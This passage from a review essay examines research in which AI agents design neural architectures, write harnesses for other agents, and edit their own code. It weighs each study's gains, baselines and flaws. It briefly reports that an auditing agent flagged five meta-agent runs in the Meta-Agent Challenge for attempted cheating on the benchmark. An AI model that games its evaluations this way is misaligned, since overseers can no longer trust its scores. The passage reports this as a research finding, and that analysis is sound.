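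At 1.3 billion weights, DeltaNet averaged 51.04% across 14 accuracy benchmarks, and Mamba2, a strong human-designed rival, averaged 51.38%. The five new designs scored 52.01%, 51.79%, 51.61%, 51.48% and 51.11%. Xu and colleagues correctly describe the best design's gain over DeltaNet as nearly three times Mamba2's (0.97 points against 0.34), but the fifth design scored below Mamba2. The average gain over DeltaNet was 0.77 points on benchmarks the search had used and 0.29 points on new ones. The new designs also trained 18% to 32% more slowly than DeltaNet and needed 42% to 99% more memory, so part of the gain may come from doing more computation per word.

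I think this is a modest improvement, and the origins of the ideas are more interesting. Xu and colleagues asked a language model to classify where each component came from. About 52% came from the human literature, 38% from the system's own earlier experiments and 10% from neither. Among the 105 best designs, the share from neither source fell to 6.6%, and these designs relied heavily on gates and convolutions, which are standard parts.

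The human-built loop around the models mattered too. Xu and colleagues gave ASI-Arch and OpenEvolve, a general-purpose evolutionary program, the same language model and 120 attempts each. ASI-Arch produced a usable design on 37.4% of attempts and OpenEvolve on 8.3%. The human reading list seems replaceable, since the search did about as well when GPT-5.5 compiled the notes instead.

### Arranging known parts and inventing new ones

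In *Agentic Discovery of Neural Architectures*, Pepe, Lin and colleagues (2026) separate two jobs that ASI-Arch combines. In their first system, AIRA-Compose, 11 agents had 24 hours to arrange basic computing blocks into whole networks. The agents tested candidates with millions of weights and scaled the best up to 350 million, 1 billion and 3 billion. The search produced 14 designs, some built from Transformer blocks and others mixing in Mamba blocks, which use a recurrent memory. When trained at 1 billion weights, the designs consistently beat Meta's Llama 3.2, released in 2024, and the designs from Composer, an earlier automated search. The two designs that Pepe and colleagues highlight improved accuracy on later tasks by 2.4% and 3.8% over Llama 3.2.

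The second system, AIRA-Design, used 20 agents to write new attention mechanisms, among other things. On Long Range Arena, a benchmark of tasks with long inputs, the agents' designs came within 2.3% of the best human result on document matching and 2.6% on text classification, but did not match the human result on either task.

The baselines were different in the two comparisons. Llama 3.2 is a conventional general-purpose design, while the top scores on Long Range Arena come from people who spent years on those tasks. Agents may well be better at arranging parts than at inventing them, but the difference in baselines could also explain the results.

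### A team of sixteen agents

In *Building AI Research Teams for Autonomous Discovery of Linear Attention Architectures*, Liu, An and colleagues (2026) asked how to organise agents when each experiment is expensive. They gave each of 16 GPT-6 Astra agents a profile of about 2,000 words on a different field, such as Bayesian filtering, cache design or continual learning. The agents kept private notes and could all read a shared record of proposals and results.

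The team had 80 iterations. In each one, an agent proposed a change to the memory mechanism, and two reviewer agents checked the mathematics and the novelty. A separate agent wrote the code, and the system trained the network at about 150 million weights. The proposing agent then wrote down what it had learned. After a first round in which every agent had one turn, a fixed rule picked the agent with the highest score

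Aᵢ = r̄ᵢ + c√(log ΣₖNₖ / Nᵢ),

where r̄ᵢ is agent i's average reward, Nᵢ is how many turns it has had, and both give recent turns more weight. The square root is a bonus for agents with few turns. An agent earned a reward only by beating the best design the team had when its turn began.

The baseline was Gated DeltaNet-2 (GDN2), a 2026 design by Ali Hatamizadeh, Yejin Choi and Jan Kautz that extends DeltaNet with separate gates for erasing old content and writing new content. Liu and colleagues gave every design the same amount of computation, which is a fairer comparison than training every network on the same text. Designs that needed more computation per token therefore trained on less text. The researchers also rejected any design whose training steps took more than 1.2 times as long as GDN2's.

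Of the 80 iterations, 63 produced a design that the team could train and evaluate. The best was Context-First DeltaNet (CFDN), from iteration 68.

### How Context-First DeltaNet works

GDN2 keeps everything in the matrix S. If the values in a text all share a common part, S has to store that part again under every key. CFDN adds a single vector m that contributes the same amount to every lookup, so it can store the common part once.

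For each word fragment, the layer first fades the old matrix slightly, giving S̄ₜ, and then makes four calculations:

1. δₜ = wₜ⊙vₜ − (S̄ₜᵀeₜ + cβₜmₜ₋₁)
2. mₜ = mₜ₋₁ + (c/κₜ)δₜ
3. δ′ₜ = wₜ⊙vₜ − S̄ₜᵀeₜ − cβₜmₜ
4. Sₜ = S̄ₜ + (aₜ/κₜ)(δ′ₜ)ᵀ

In the first line, wₜ⊙vₜ is the value after the write gate has scaled each entry, and the bracket is the combined prediction of the matrix and the vector, so δₜ is their joint error. The second line corrects the vector. The third recalculates the error with the corrected vector, and the fourth uses the remaining error to correct the matrix.

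The address aₜ is the key measured from a learned origin μ and slightly rescaled, eₜ is the same address after the erase gate, and βₜ is the average of the erase gate. The vector's weight is c. Since keys have length 1, κₜ equals |aₜ|² + c², the squared length of the address with c added as an extra coordinate. Dividing by κₜ keeps a correction from overshooting when the origin moves.

Substituting the second line into the third gives

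δ′ₜ = (1 − c²βₜ/κₜ)δₜ.

The two corrections therefore simplify to one update, which matters because training has to process long stretches of text in parallel. The change is also small. At the start of training, c² is 1/128, so the vector reduces the error passed to the matrix by less than 1%, and the design's limits on c and μ cap the reduction at about 16%.

The update order matters more for the vector. If the matrix were updated first, the vector would receive only (1 − aₜᵀeₜ/κₜ)δₜ, which is close to zero when the erase gates are near 1, so it would have almost nothing to learn from.

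Four agents developed this design. One with a background in linear attention added the vector, building on a published human design that stores a similar offset. Another made the origin learnable. An agent with a profile in adaptive filtering added the scaling by κ, a standard move in that field. The next revision corrected the matrix first, which improved text prediction but hurt common-sense reasoning and retrieval. After reading those results, an agent with a profile in predictive representations reversed the order. A competent researcher might have taken each of these steps, and the last one made good use of a failed experiment.

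### How good the discovery was

Liu and colleagues trained CFDN and three human designs again at about 1.3 billion weights. GDN is the predecessor of GDN2, and KDA is a related design from the Chinese company Moonshot. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower perplexity is better.

| Test at 1.3 billion weights | GDN | KDA | GDN2 | CFDN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity on WikiText | 16.27 | 16.05 | 16.05 | 15.74 |
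| Perplexity on LAMBADA | 12.04 | 11.66 | 11.22 | 11.04 |
| Common-sense reasoning (%) | 53.73 | 53.90 | 52.65 | 54.53 |
| Finding planted facts (%) | 54.99 | 59.11 | 66.86 | 67.29 |
| Retrieval from real documents (%) | 33.17 | 32.47 | 32.52 | 33.41 |

CFDN has the best result in every row, though it leads the next-best method by just 0.2 to 0.7 points in the three accuracy rows. Liu and colleagues list a single random seed for training, so it is hard to know how much of that lead would remain if the training were repeated. The consistency across rows is mildly reassuring.

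The search relied on a test that needed less compute than the full one but gave badly misleading results on one task. In the planted-fact tasks, the search test gave the network the first fragment of the answer, then checked each later fragment with the correct earlier ones filled in. The full test made the network write out the answer. On the S-NIAH-1 task, with a text of about 4,000 fragments, CFDN at 150 million weights scored 98.4% on the search test, against 25.0% for GDN2, but only 1.0% on the full test, against 19.2% for GDN2.

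That one task supplied about three fifths of CFDN's gain in retrieval during the search. The gains on another task, S-NIAH-2, held up on the full test, and at 1.3 billion weights CFDN handled S-NIAH-1 almost perfectly up to 4,000 fragments. The team therefore found a useful design, but chose it partly because of a score that meant much less than it seemed to. This could happen without any agent trying to cheat, because a search that keeps the highest of 63 scores tends to select for any errors in the scoring.

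The choice of score also affected what the team designed. When Liu and colleagues repeated the search with text prediction as the only goal, the winning design had a lower perplexity on LAMBADA (46.40, against 52.33 for CFDN at the same scale). But it scored 42.25% on common-sense reasoning, below both CFDN and GDN2, the baseline it was meant to improve on.

Liu and colleagues also ran ablations of the team. They report the utility of each search's best result, which is its average improvement over GDN2 on text prediction, common-sense reasoning and retrieval, with each improvement scaled by that measure's usual variability.

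| Version of the team | Best utility | Designs that beat the design they built on |
|---|---|---|
| Full team | 1.04 | 9 of 41 |
| No specialist profiles | 0.54 | 12 of 42 |
| No private notes between turns | 0.56 | 5 of 32 |
| Agents take turns in fixed order | 0.76 | 15 of 46 |

The team without profiles found its best design at iteration 22 and never improved on it. This fits Liu and colleagues' conclusion that varied backgrounds help a team escape dead ends. But each version ran only once, and the best of several dozen attempts varies a lot from run to run. The full team also did worse than two of the three ablations in the last column. Agents without profiles, or with fixed turns, improved on an earlier design more often. The full team's advantage is that its best few successes were larger, and the flawed retrieval test contributed to at least one of those.

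### Whether agents search or recall

A language model that proposes a good design may be searching, using results to decide what to try next, or it may be recalling published designs. Jeong, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Agentic Neural Architecture Search*, ran the most useful test of the difference, because their system, AgentNAS, works in three separate stages. First, a language model (Claude Sonnet 4.6 in the main experiments) proposes up to 160 networks for a task and sees how each one performs. Next, it divides the best network into up to 20 slots and proposes up to eight alternative modules for each. Finally, a conventional evolutionary search tries up to 160 combinations of these modules.

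AgentNAS beat the published results, including specialist human designs, on 11 of 17 small tasks. Its first stage alone beat them on 10. The model did not rely only on recall. On a task of classifying images projected onto a sphere, the first network it proposed still had a 68.4% error rate after 160 rounds of tuning the training settings. When the model could also change the network, the error fell to 45.1%.

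The proposals then stopped improving. On several combinations of task and model, using the remaining budget for conventional search gave a better network than asking the model for more ideas. Jeong and colleagues explain that a language model's proposals are close to independent samples, while a conventional search systematically tests how the parts combine. Over ten repeats on six tasks, the conventional stage gave a statistically significant gain on three. On the sphere task, for example, it reduced error from 47.4% to 45.2%. On the other three tasks, it made the average test result slightly worse.

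Random search again did about as well as evolution in the space that the language model had written, with each winning three of six tasks. It also did far better there than in einspace, a large space that people had built from general rules. On the CIFARTile task, 160 random draws from the model's space reached 11.3% error, while 1,000 random draws from einspace reached 69.1%. This comparison favours the model's space, because the model had already used up to 160 trials to find the network at its centre. Even so, a language model can now write a space in which good designs are common, as people did for DARTS. Weaker models did this less reliably. The small open model Qwen3.6 proposed good starting networks but then filled some slots with defective parts.

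The search can only find designs that the model includes in the search space. On a task about fluid flow through porous material, three Claude models all proposed a Fourier neural operator, the well-known human design for such problems. Claude Sonnet's alternatives all kept the same central operation, so the search had nothing meaningful to choose between. Claude Opus included an alternative that changed this operation, and the search picked it and got better results.

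*When AI Designs AI* (2026) breaks human and agent designs for several AI tasks into modules and places them in a shared space to show which choices are new. Agents occasionally matched or beat the best human method, but most of their designs recombined choices already found in human methods. The 10% originality figure from ASI-Arch is consistent with this, as is CFDN's use of earlier designs.

Human researchers also recombine existing ideas, and most published architectures are variations on older ones. Xu and colleagues even argue that low originality is desirable in a specialised field, and they are probably right if the goal is to find a better layer this year. Low originality matters more for sustained self-improvement, because recombination depends on existing components, and the evidence so far is that agents add new ones slowly.

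### Ten thousand experiments from a menu

In *Auto Researching, not hyperparameter tuning*, Li (2026) asked whether AI agents explored different architectures or merely adjusted hyperparameters, which are settings such as the learning rate. Li analysed 10,469 experiments on detecting collisions in dashcam video, which agents running Claude Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro carried out over 27 days. In the experiments Li could analyse after the last bug fix, the choice of architecture explained 94% of the variation in scores. Li takes this as a sign that the agents did search for architectures.

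The 94% figure doesn't really support that, because architecture would also make a large difference to the score on this task if someone had chosen the designs at random. Li's check on a second dataset used 31 randomly chosen designs and no agent, and architecture still explained 75% of the variation. When Li took equal numbers of experiments from each architecture in the first dataset, the 94% fell to 50%.

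The range of architectures was also limited. The agents mostly chose from six pretrained video or image networks, five modules for handling time and four ways of pooling the output. Together with the training settings, these options made 108,000 combinations, of which the agents tried 2.4%. Almost all the benefit came from picking the one pretrained network made for video. Among experiments that used it, the choice of time module explained only 3.5% of the variation. The agents went beyond the given options once, when they proposed joining the outputs of three pretrained networks, and the best version of that design ranked tenth.

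Li's comparison of the agents with fresh random draws from the same menu is a better test. After 50 experiments, the agents' best score was 0.985 and the random search's was 0.965. Both are higher than 0.9245, which Li reports as the best result of the whole campaign, so these scores evidently aren't comparable with the campaign's, and only the gap between the agents and random search is very informative. That gap suggests that the agents' background knowledge helped them start in a good region.

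When an experiment in the study crashed, a language model read the error and proposed a fix, and 52 of 64 such repairs worked the first time. But three bugs that produced no error message misconfigured about 8,975 experiments. One made the code ignore the agents' choice of loss function, and another made it ignore their choice of pooling. A fourth fault caused the system to score thousands of designs on contaminated test data. People found and fixed all four, and the best score jumped after each fix. For most of the campaign, then, the agents were drawing lessons from experiments that hadn't tested what they intended.

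### The network that does the designing

In these systems, a large commercial model designed a much smaller network. None of them redesigned the network it was running on.

| Search | What did the designing | Largest network it designed and trained | What people fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zoph and Le | A small recurrent controller | An image classifier | The options for each layer, the task and the reward |
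| ASI-Arch | o3 and GPT-4.1 | 1.3 billion weights | The family of designs, the score and the notes from the literature |
| Team of 16 agents | GPT-6 Astra | 1.3 billion weights | The surrounding network, the tests and the rule for choosing agents |
| AgentNAS | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Networks that fit on one older GPU | The tasks, the budgets and the three stages |
| Li's dashcam search | Claude Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro | A module on top of a frozen pretrained network | The menu and the test data |

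Finding CFDN did not change GPT-6 Astra's ability to design memory mechanisms. The team was better informed afterward because its notes and shared record had grown, but that was a change to the harness. The network that improved was a different model, with 1.3 billion weights, which could not have done the research.

To close the loop, a developer would have to train a full-size model on a design that agents had found, use the new model to run the search, and check whether it found better designs than the old one from the same starting point. This is the swap test with a very expensive training run in the middle. The design would also have to keep its advantage at a much larger scale, and the evidence on that is thin. Between 150 million and 1.3 billion weights, CFDN's lead over GDN2 on planted facts shrank from 4.0 points to 0.4, while on common-sense reasoning CFDN went from slightly behind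 to 1.9 points ahead.

The benchmarks measure how well a small network predicts text, answers multiple-choice questions and finds facts in a document. These are reasonable tests of a memory mechanism, but none of them requires a long chain of reasoning, so a high score is little evidence about whether the network would be a better researcher.

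## Agents that design other agents

An automated search can test a new harness without training, using only the model calls in each trial. Since 2024, several groups have therefore had one agent, the meta-agent, write the harness for another, the task agent.

### Meta Agent Search

Hu, Lu and Clune (2024), in *Automated Design of Agentic Systems*, divide this kind of research into the same three parts as neural architecture search: a search space, a search strategy and a way of scoring designs. Their search space is every design that can be written in Python. They supplied fewer than 100 lines of framework code, mainly functions for calling a language model and formatting its prompts. Each design is a single function that takes a task and returns an answer. The function may call the model many times with different instructions, run code or compare answers.

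Their algorithm, Meta Agent Search, works as follows:

1. The researchers fill an archive with known hand-made designs, each with its code and score.
2. The meta-agent reads the archive, describes an idea for a new agent and writes the code. Its prompt asks for "interestingly new" agents and encourages it to borrow from academic papers.
3. It checks the proposal twice. The first check asks whether the design really differs from those in the archive and whether the code does what it should. The second compares the code with a list of common mistakes that the researchers wrote.
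4. The system scores the new agent on validation tasks. If the code crashes, the meta-agent reads the error message and tries again, up to five times.
5. The new agent goes into the archive with its score, and the next round begins.

A run lasted 25 or 30 rounds and cost $300 to $500. OpenAI's GPT-4o was the meta-agent, and the task agents ran on the weaker GPT-3.5. Both models are long out of date, so the scores are better evidence about the method than about what agents can do now.

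The best design for one set of puzzles shows what the search produced. Each puzzle in the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) has a few pairs of coloured grids. A hidden rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and the solver has to apply that rule to a new grid. Hu and colleagues used easy puzzles with grids no larger than 5 × 5 and had the agents write a program for the rule. The winning agent works like this:

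1. Five separate calls to the model each write a program. The agent runs the programs on the puzzle's examples and drops any that get none right.
2. For each remaining program, one call gives feedback in the style of a human reviewer.
3. Three more calls criticise the program as experts in efficiency, readability and simplicity.
4. The agent combines the feedback and revises each program three times, running it on the examples after each revision.
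5. A final call sees the three programs that solved the most examples and writes the one that produces the answer.

This agent solved 13.7% of 60 test puzzles, against 8.0% for the best hand-made design. According to Hu and colleagues, the search built it up in stages, adding several attempts followed by refinement in round 3, varied feedback in round 5, expert reviewers in round 11 and human-like feedback in round 12.

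The comparison is somewhat unfair because the winning agent can make up to 41 calls per puzzle, while plain chain of thought makes one and Self-Refine, in which a model criticises and revises its own answer, makes at most 11. A flaw in the agent's code also scrambles the feedback used to revise the program. To remove repetition, the code splits the text into words and keeps one copy of each, in no particular order. The agent scored best anyway, so much of its advantage may have come from writing several programs and running them on the examples, rather than from the expert advice.

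On four other benchmarks, the search beat all the hand-made designs:

| Test | Best hand-made design | Meta Agent Search | Search from an empty archive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading comprehension (F1 score, out of 100) | 65.8 | 79.4 | 73.9 |
| Mathematics (%) | 39.0 | 53.4 | 67.5 |
| Mixed subjects (%) | 65.9 | 69.6 | 68.5 |
| Graduate-level science (%) | 31.6 | 34.6 | 32.7 |

The first two gains are large, but the other two are about the size of the margin of error, roughly three points either way. Hu and colleagues suggest that GPT-3.5 lacked the knowledge to answer many of the harder questions, and a harness without outside sources can't supply it.

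### Whether the archive helps

In mathematics, the search did much better when it started without any hand-made designs. El, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2025), in *Inefficiencies of Meta Agents for Agent Design*, tested more directly whether a meta-agent learns from earlier designs. They ran the same kind of search on the same four benchmarks and varied only which earlier designs the meta-agent was given. Averaged over the benchmarks, the best starting design scored 49.0 on held-out questions. A meta-agent given the whole archive, as in Meta Agent Search, reached 52.2. One given only the seven starting designs, and none of its own, reached 55.9. One given the seven best designs so far reached 55.2.

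Most of the gain came from asking a language model for a new agent many times and keeping the best one. Jeong and colleagues found something similar for networks, where a model's successive proposals were close to independent samples. On all four of El and colleagues' benchmarks, the version with the full archive scored below the one that ignored its own designs, though most of the average difference came from mathematics. They ran each version only three times, and scores varied a lot between runs.

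In one study, agents designed by other agents had a lower cost per correct answer than hand-made ones on two benchmarks, but only after about 15,000 questions, once the cost of the search was included. On the other two benchmarks, their cost never fell below that of the hand-made designs.

### Meta-Harness and what the designer can read

The archive may have helped so little because the meta-agent saw each design's code and score, but not what happened when the design ran. *Meta-Harness* (Lee, Nair and colleagues, 2026) saves the source code and scores of every harness it tries, along with full execution traces that record each prompt, tool call and output. The designer, Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code running Claude Opus 4.6, searches these files with ordinary terminal commands and decides which earlier harness to build on, if any.

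One trial can produce up to 10 million tokens (word fragments) of records, whereas earlier methods gave the designer at most about 30,000 tokens per step. In the most demanding setting, the designer read a median of 82 files per round. A typical run covers about 60 harnesses in 20 rounds and takes a few hours.

In an ablation on text classification, the designer's median harness got 34.6% of the search tasks right when the designer saw only code and scores, and 34.9% when it also saw summaries written by a language model. With the full traces, the median was 50.0%, higher than the score of the best harness from either restricted version.

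In one search, the designer agent's first two harnesses each combined a structural fix with a rewritten prompt, and both did worse than the starting point. The agent suspected the prompt because both harnesses had changed it, so it tested the structural fixes separately. After further failures, it tried a small addition that left the working parts unchanged, which produced the best harness of the run. This is a reasonable way to debug, and it depends on being able to compare earlier attempts in detail.

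Lee and colleagues report gains in three areas:

- **Text classification:** The chosen harness got 48.6% of held-out examples right, against 40.9% for the best hand-made one, while adding less than a quarter as much text to the prompt. It was 16 points better at predicting criminal charges and 9 points better at diagnosing diseases from symptoms, but 2 points worse on the third dataset, about chemical reactions. On nine new datasets the gap was smaller, at 73.1% against 70.2%.
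- **Mathematics:** A harness that looks up similar solved problems improved accuracy on 200 olympiad-level problems by an average of 4.7 points across five models, four of which the search had not used. It beat a standard keyword search, however, by only 1.3 points.
- **Terminal work:** On TerminalBench-2, a set of 89 long tasks that an agent carries out through a command line, the best harness for Opus 4.6 scored 76.4%. The best hand-made harness from which the search started scored 74.7%.

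The last result is weak evidence of a better harness. The search used the same 89 tasks as the final test, and 1.7 points is one or two tasks. Lee and colleagues say they reused the tasks because the benchmark is too small to split, and they checked the harness for text copied from particular tasks. Another hand-made harness has a reported score of 81.8%, though Lee and colleagues couldn't reproduce it.

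The terminal experiment is still the closest of the three to a model designing the structure it reasons with, because Opus 4.6 both wrote the harness and ran inside it. With the same model, Claude Code scores 58.0% on this benchmark, 18 points less than the new harness. But the search started from a harness that people had written, which already provided most of that gain. The designer also worked in Claude Code throughout, so its discoveries did not improve how it worked.

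### The Meta-Agent Challenge

In both of these systems, researchers built and tuned the loop around the designer. In June 2026, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Meta-Agent Challenge*, tested whether general-purpose coding agents can do the whole job without such a loop. The meta-agent gets a sandboxed computer, practice tasks, a service that scores its drafts on them, and access to a fixed language model. It has to write a program A, the task agent, that does as well as possible on a hidden test:

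A* = arg max Score(A, D_test), over all valid programs A,

subject to

Time_dev(M) ≤ T_dev, Cost(M) ≤ R_dev, Time_test(A) ≤ T_test, Cost(A) ≤ R_test.

M is the meta-agent and D_test is the set of hidden tasks. T_dev and R_dev limit the time and the model calls that M may use during development, while T_test and R_test limit the finished program, A. M has no access to D_test, so it has to improve A using A's results on the practice tasks. When the development time runs out, the system runs A once on D_test.

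Meta-agents had 12 hours for mathematics, science and programming, where the task agent had to run on Qwen3-8B, a small open model. They had 24 hours for the two kinds of long task, where the task agent had to run on Claude Haiku 4.5. In most cases, the meta-agents were therefore designing for models weaker than themselves, as GPT-4o did in Meta Agent Search.

| Domain | Practice tasks | Hidden test | "Human baseline" | Best average by a meta-agent |
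|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics | 60 AIME problems, 2022–23 | 60 AIME problems, 2024–25 | 0.733 (Naive Agent) | 0.783 (Claude Sonnet 4.6) |
| Graduate-level science | 591 questions from Humanity's Last Exam | 198 questions from GPQA Diamond | 0.597 (Naive Agent) | 0.572 (Claude Opus 4.6) |
| Competitive programming | 732 LiveCodeBench problems | 323 LiveCodeBench problems | 0.555 (Naive Agent) | 0.557 (Claude Opus 4.6) |
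| Fixing bugs in real software | 250 SWE-Bench Verified tasks | 250 SWE-Bench Verified tasks | 0.637 (Terminus-2) | 0.609 (Claude Opus 4.7) |
| Long terminal tasks | Terminal Bench Pro | Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 0.326 (Terminus-2) | 0.393 (Claude Opus 4.7) |

Lu and colleagues use programs as their "human baselines". For bug fixing and terminal tasks, the baselines are Terminus-2 and OpenHands, established agent frameworks that engineers developed over time. Lu and colleagues also use the Naive Agent, a minimal, untuned program with a standard prompt, which they describe as a lower bound. By elimination, it must be the baseline in mathematics, science and programming. None of the baselines was built by a person who had the same tools and the same 12 or 24 hours.

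Lu and colleagues tested 39 pairings of a meta-agent with a domain, running each three times. Only five averaged above the human baseline, counting only Terminus-2 in the domains with two baselines. Three of those five beat only the Naive Agent, and two of the three did so by less than one test problem on average. In science, none of the seven meta-agents beat a standard prompt after working for up to 12 hours. The practice questions there came from a different benchmark than the test, so tuning an agent to them may have helped little on the test.

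The results on terminal tasks are much better. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.393 against 0.326 for Terminus-2, and its worst run beat the best Terminus-2 run. DeepSeek-v4-Pro, an open-weight model, averaged 0.345. On bug fixing, Opus 4.7 beat OpenHands (0.544) on average but not Terminus-2. Two of its three runs scored 0.640 and 0.652, above the Terminus-2 average, but the third scored 0.536.

Scores often varied widely between runs of the same configuration. In 13 of the 39 configurations, the standard deviation across three runs was above 0.1, while the largest for any human baseline was 0.053. Claude Sonnet 4.6, for example, scored 0.565, 0.585 and 0.000 in its three science runs. A developer could reduce the problem by running the design process several times and keeping the agent that does best on the practice tasks, so the averages probably understate what these models can achieve with repeated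 runs. An auditing agent flagged five runs for attempted cheating, but none of the attempts raised a test score.

Lu and colleagues used the logs to test how well six features of each run predicted its final score. The best predictors were total running time and the average gap between requests to score a draft, both of which were longer in better runs. The number of requests predicted very little. These are only correlations, and stronger models may simply work for longer, so it's unclear whether a weaker model would benefit from slowing down.

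In poor runs, some meta-agents settled on a minimal design and stopped, while others committed early to a bad approach and spent the remaining hours fixing small errors in it. The meta-agents and the agents they wrote rarely kept track of the time. Several scores of zero came from task agents that didn't save answers as they went and lost them all when the test timed out.

The count of 5 in 39 is a poor guide to later models because results changed quickly from one model to the next. Between Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, the average score rose from 0.443 to 0.609 on bug fixing and from 0.262 to 0.393 on terminal tasks, where Opus 4.7 also took 46% less time.

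### Invention and recombination

The best task agents in the challenge were fairly simple. In mathematics, science and programming, they asked the model the same question many times in parallel and took a majority vote. They varied the prompts so that the votes wouldn't all repeat one mistake, ran code to check calculations, and adjusted the number of attempts to the time left. None of the top agents used tree search or a planner that assigns work to other agents, although research papers often feature both.

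For bug fixing and terminal tasks, the best agents ran a short loop in which the model chooses a tool, sees the result and chooses again. The best bug-fixing agent, which Opus 4.7 designed, first searches the code for functions and classes named in the bug report, so that the model starts with the relevant files. It blocks edits to the test files. When the model says it has finished, the agent checks that the code has changed and has no syntax errors, and reports any problem to the model. The best terminal agent asks the model once, just before it stops, to confirm that it has met every requirement.

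An experienced engineer would recognise all of these parts. The instructions for the mathematics task suggest voting over several solutions, converting problems to code and adding verification loops, so some of the ideas came directly from people. The instructions also suggest tree exploration, which the best agents left out. The meta-agents contributed by using evidence from the practice tasks to choose among known techniques and work out details like the file search.

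Rombaut (2026), in *Inside the Scaffold*, read the source code of 13 human-designed, open-source coding agents and found five basic kinds of loop, such as acting step by step, or generating a fix, testing it and repairing it. Eleven of the agents combine several loops, and seven use the step-by-step loop as their main structure, which the best meta-agents also chose. So the lack of a new kind of loop doesn't distinguish the meta-agents from most human engineers. But people did invent those five loops, and neither Meta Agent Search nor the challenge has clearly added a new one.

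### Whether elaborate designs matter once the model is strong

A more serious objection is that harness design mostly makes up for weak models, so a good enough model needs only a simple harness and perhaps several attempts.

Hu and colleagues took the best ARC agent that Meta Agent Search had found using GPT-3.5 and ran it on the stronger Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It scored 38.7%, slightly below the hand-made Self-Refine at 39.3%. Another discovered agent, with simpler feedback and more rounds of revision, reached 48.3%. In this case the stronger model still gained from a discovered design, but not from the one that worked best with the weaker model.

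*Rethinking the Value of Multi-Agent Workflow* (2026) proves that when every agent in a workflow runs on the same language model, a single agent can reproduce the workflow exactly by switching instructions at each step, provided that it sees the same context and uses the same settings. This often takes less computation too, because the model doesn't have to process shared text again for each agent. The result undermines the idea that splitting a job among several copies of a model adds anything in itself. The order of steps may still matter, since the single agent follows the same workflow.

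The strongest evidence for the objection compares methods at equal cost. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, gave each method a budget of five attempts per task on Terminal-Bench 2.1. The simplest one made five independent attempts with a fixed harness and had the model pick the best. Harness evolution spent the same budget on five rounds of rewriting the harness. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved when the methods had no access to the benchmark's tests:

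| Method | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 mini | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt, original harness | 69.9 | 75.3 | 59.4 | 68.2 |
| Five independent attempts | 74.7 | 79.2 | 62.9 | 72.3 |
| Harness evolution | 71.4 | 69.7 | 61.3 | 67.4 |

On average, harness evolution did slightly worse than leaving the harness unchanged. When the methods could use the benchmark's tests to identify successful attempts, five independent attempts solved 82.0% of tasks, and the evolved harness solved 79.0% within five attempts.

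A good harness can be reused, while independent attempts use the same compute again on every new task. This is an advantage if the harness works on new tasks, but Wang and colleagues found that the gains carried over poorly to tasks outside the search. The experiment's search was also very short, at five rounds compared with 20 in a typical run by Lee and colleagues, so it seems to provide little evidence about what a longer search would find.

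The benefit of redesigning the harness seems to depend on the task. Wang and colleagues tested long games in which the agent has to adapt to unfamiliar rules and gets frequent feedback. They found that rewriting the harness for each game worked better than revising attempts under a fixed harness with the same budget. The improvement was 80% on ARC-AGI-3 and 11% on the games in EdgeBench. *MemoHarness* (2026) also reports larger gains on long, multi-step tasks than on short programming problems that the model already solved most of the time.

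*It Takes Workflows to Evolve Better Workflows* (2026) makes the same point with workflows of several agents. With the same amount of computation, a workflow scored 40.5% on questions about long documents, and a single agent scored 48.0%. On a version of the benchmark made deliberately harder, the workflow scored 51.6% and the single agent 12.3%. The gap is partly due to the way the benchmark was made harder, which was meant to create tasks that one agent can't already solve. Still, it suggests that many comparisons find no benefit from elaborate designs because their tasks don't need them.

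### More reliable or more capable

A system that learns from its own successes needs some successes on tasks it couldn't solve before. Self-improvement therefore depends heavily on whether a new harness helps a model solve such tasks or only helps it succeed more often on tasks it could already solve.

Kim, Seo and colleagues (2026), in *Elicitation or Expansion?*, separate the two by running each harness up to 128 times on every task. If a task succeeds in c of n runs, the estimated chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

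1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. They average this over all the tasks. A harness that always solves half the tasks and never solves the others scores 50% however many attempts it gets. One that solves every task 30% of the time scores 30% with one attempt and about 97% with ten.

One experiment used the Meta-Harness method with Claude Opus 5 as the designer, a newer model than any that Lu and colleagues tested. In the criminal-charges task, the new harness made a small model, GPT-OSS-20B, much more accurate. On a single attempt, it beat the far larger GPT-OSS-120B in a plain harness by 16 points. This lead was gone by the eleventh attempt. After 64 attempts, the small model had solved 56% of the tasks and the large one 60%. With its original harness, the small model had solved 53 of the 100 tasks at least once. With the new harness,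 it solved 49 of these and 7 others, so most of the gain in accuracy came from tasks that it could already solve some of the time.

A harness can extend what a model can do when the agent has to find information. One question was about the producer of the film *Blow Out*. The original harness used the question as its second search query and never found the page it needed in 128 attempts. The new harness instead searched for a name from the first results. It found the page 125 times and gave the right answer 122 times.

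Even so, the small model still trailed on the hardest questions. Kim and colleagues ran Qwen3-8B, which has 8 billion weights, in each of the 40 harnesses from one search. On these questions, it did worse in every harness than the larger Qwen3-32B did in the original one, however many attempts were allowed. When they repeated the search with more hard questions, the small model's first-attempt success on those questions rose from 56.9% to 59.3%, nearly level with the larger model. The share it solved at least once in 128 attempts stayed at 73.2%, against 78.0% for the larger model.

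## Agents that rewrite their own code

A coding agent is a program, so it can edit its own source code like any other code. If an edit makes the agent a better programmer, that improvement carries over to its next edit. In Meta Agent Search and Meta-Harness, by contrast, the designer was no better at the end of each run than at the start.

### Two early attempts

Eric Zelikman, Eliana Lorch, Lester Mackey and Adam Tauman Kalai built the first of these systems on a language model that drew wide attention, and described it in *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)* (2023). Its core is an "improver", a short program that takes another program, a way of scoring it and access to a language model L, and returns a revised program. People write the first improver, I₀. The system then runs each improver on its own code:

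Iₜ = Iₜ₋₁(û, Iₜ₋₁, L).

The score û measures how much an improver helps with programs for other tasks. Only the improver's code can change, while the language model and the score stay fixed. But that code is the improvement procedure itself, so STOP already edited the part that many later systems leave at least partly fixed.

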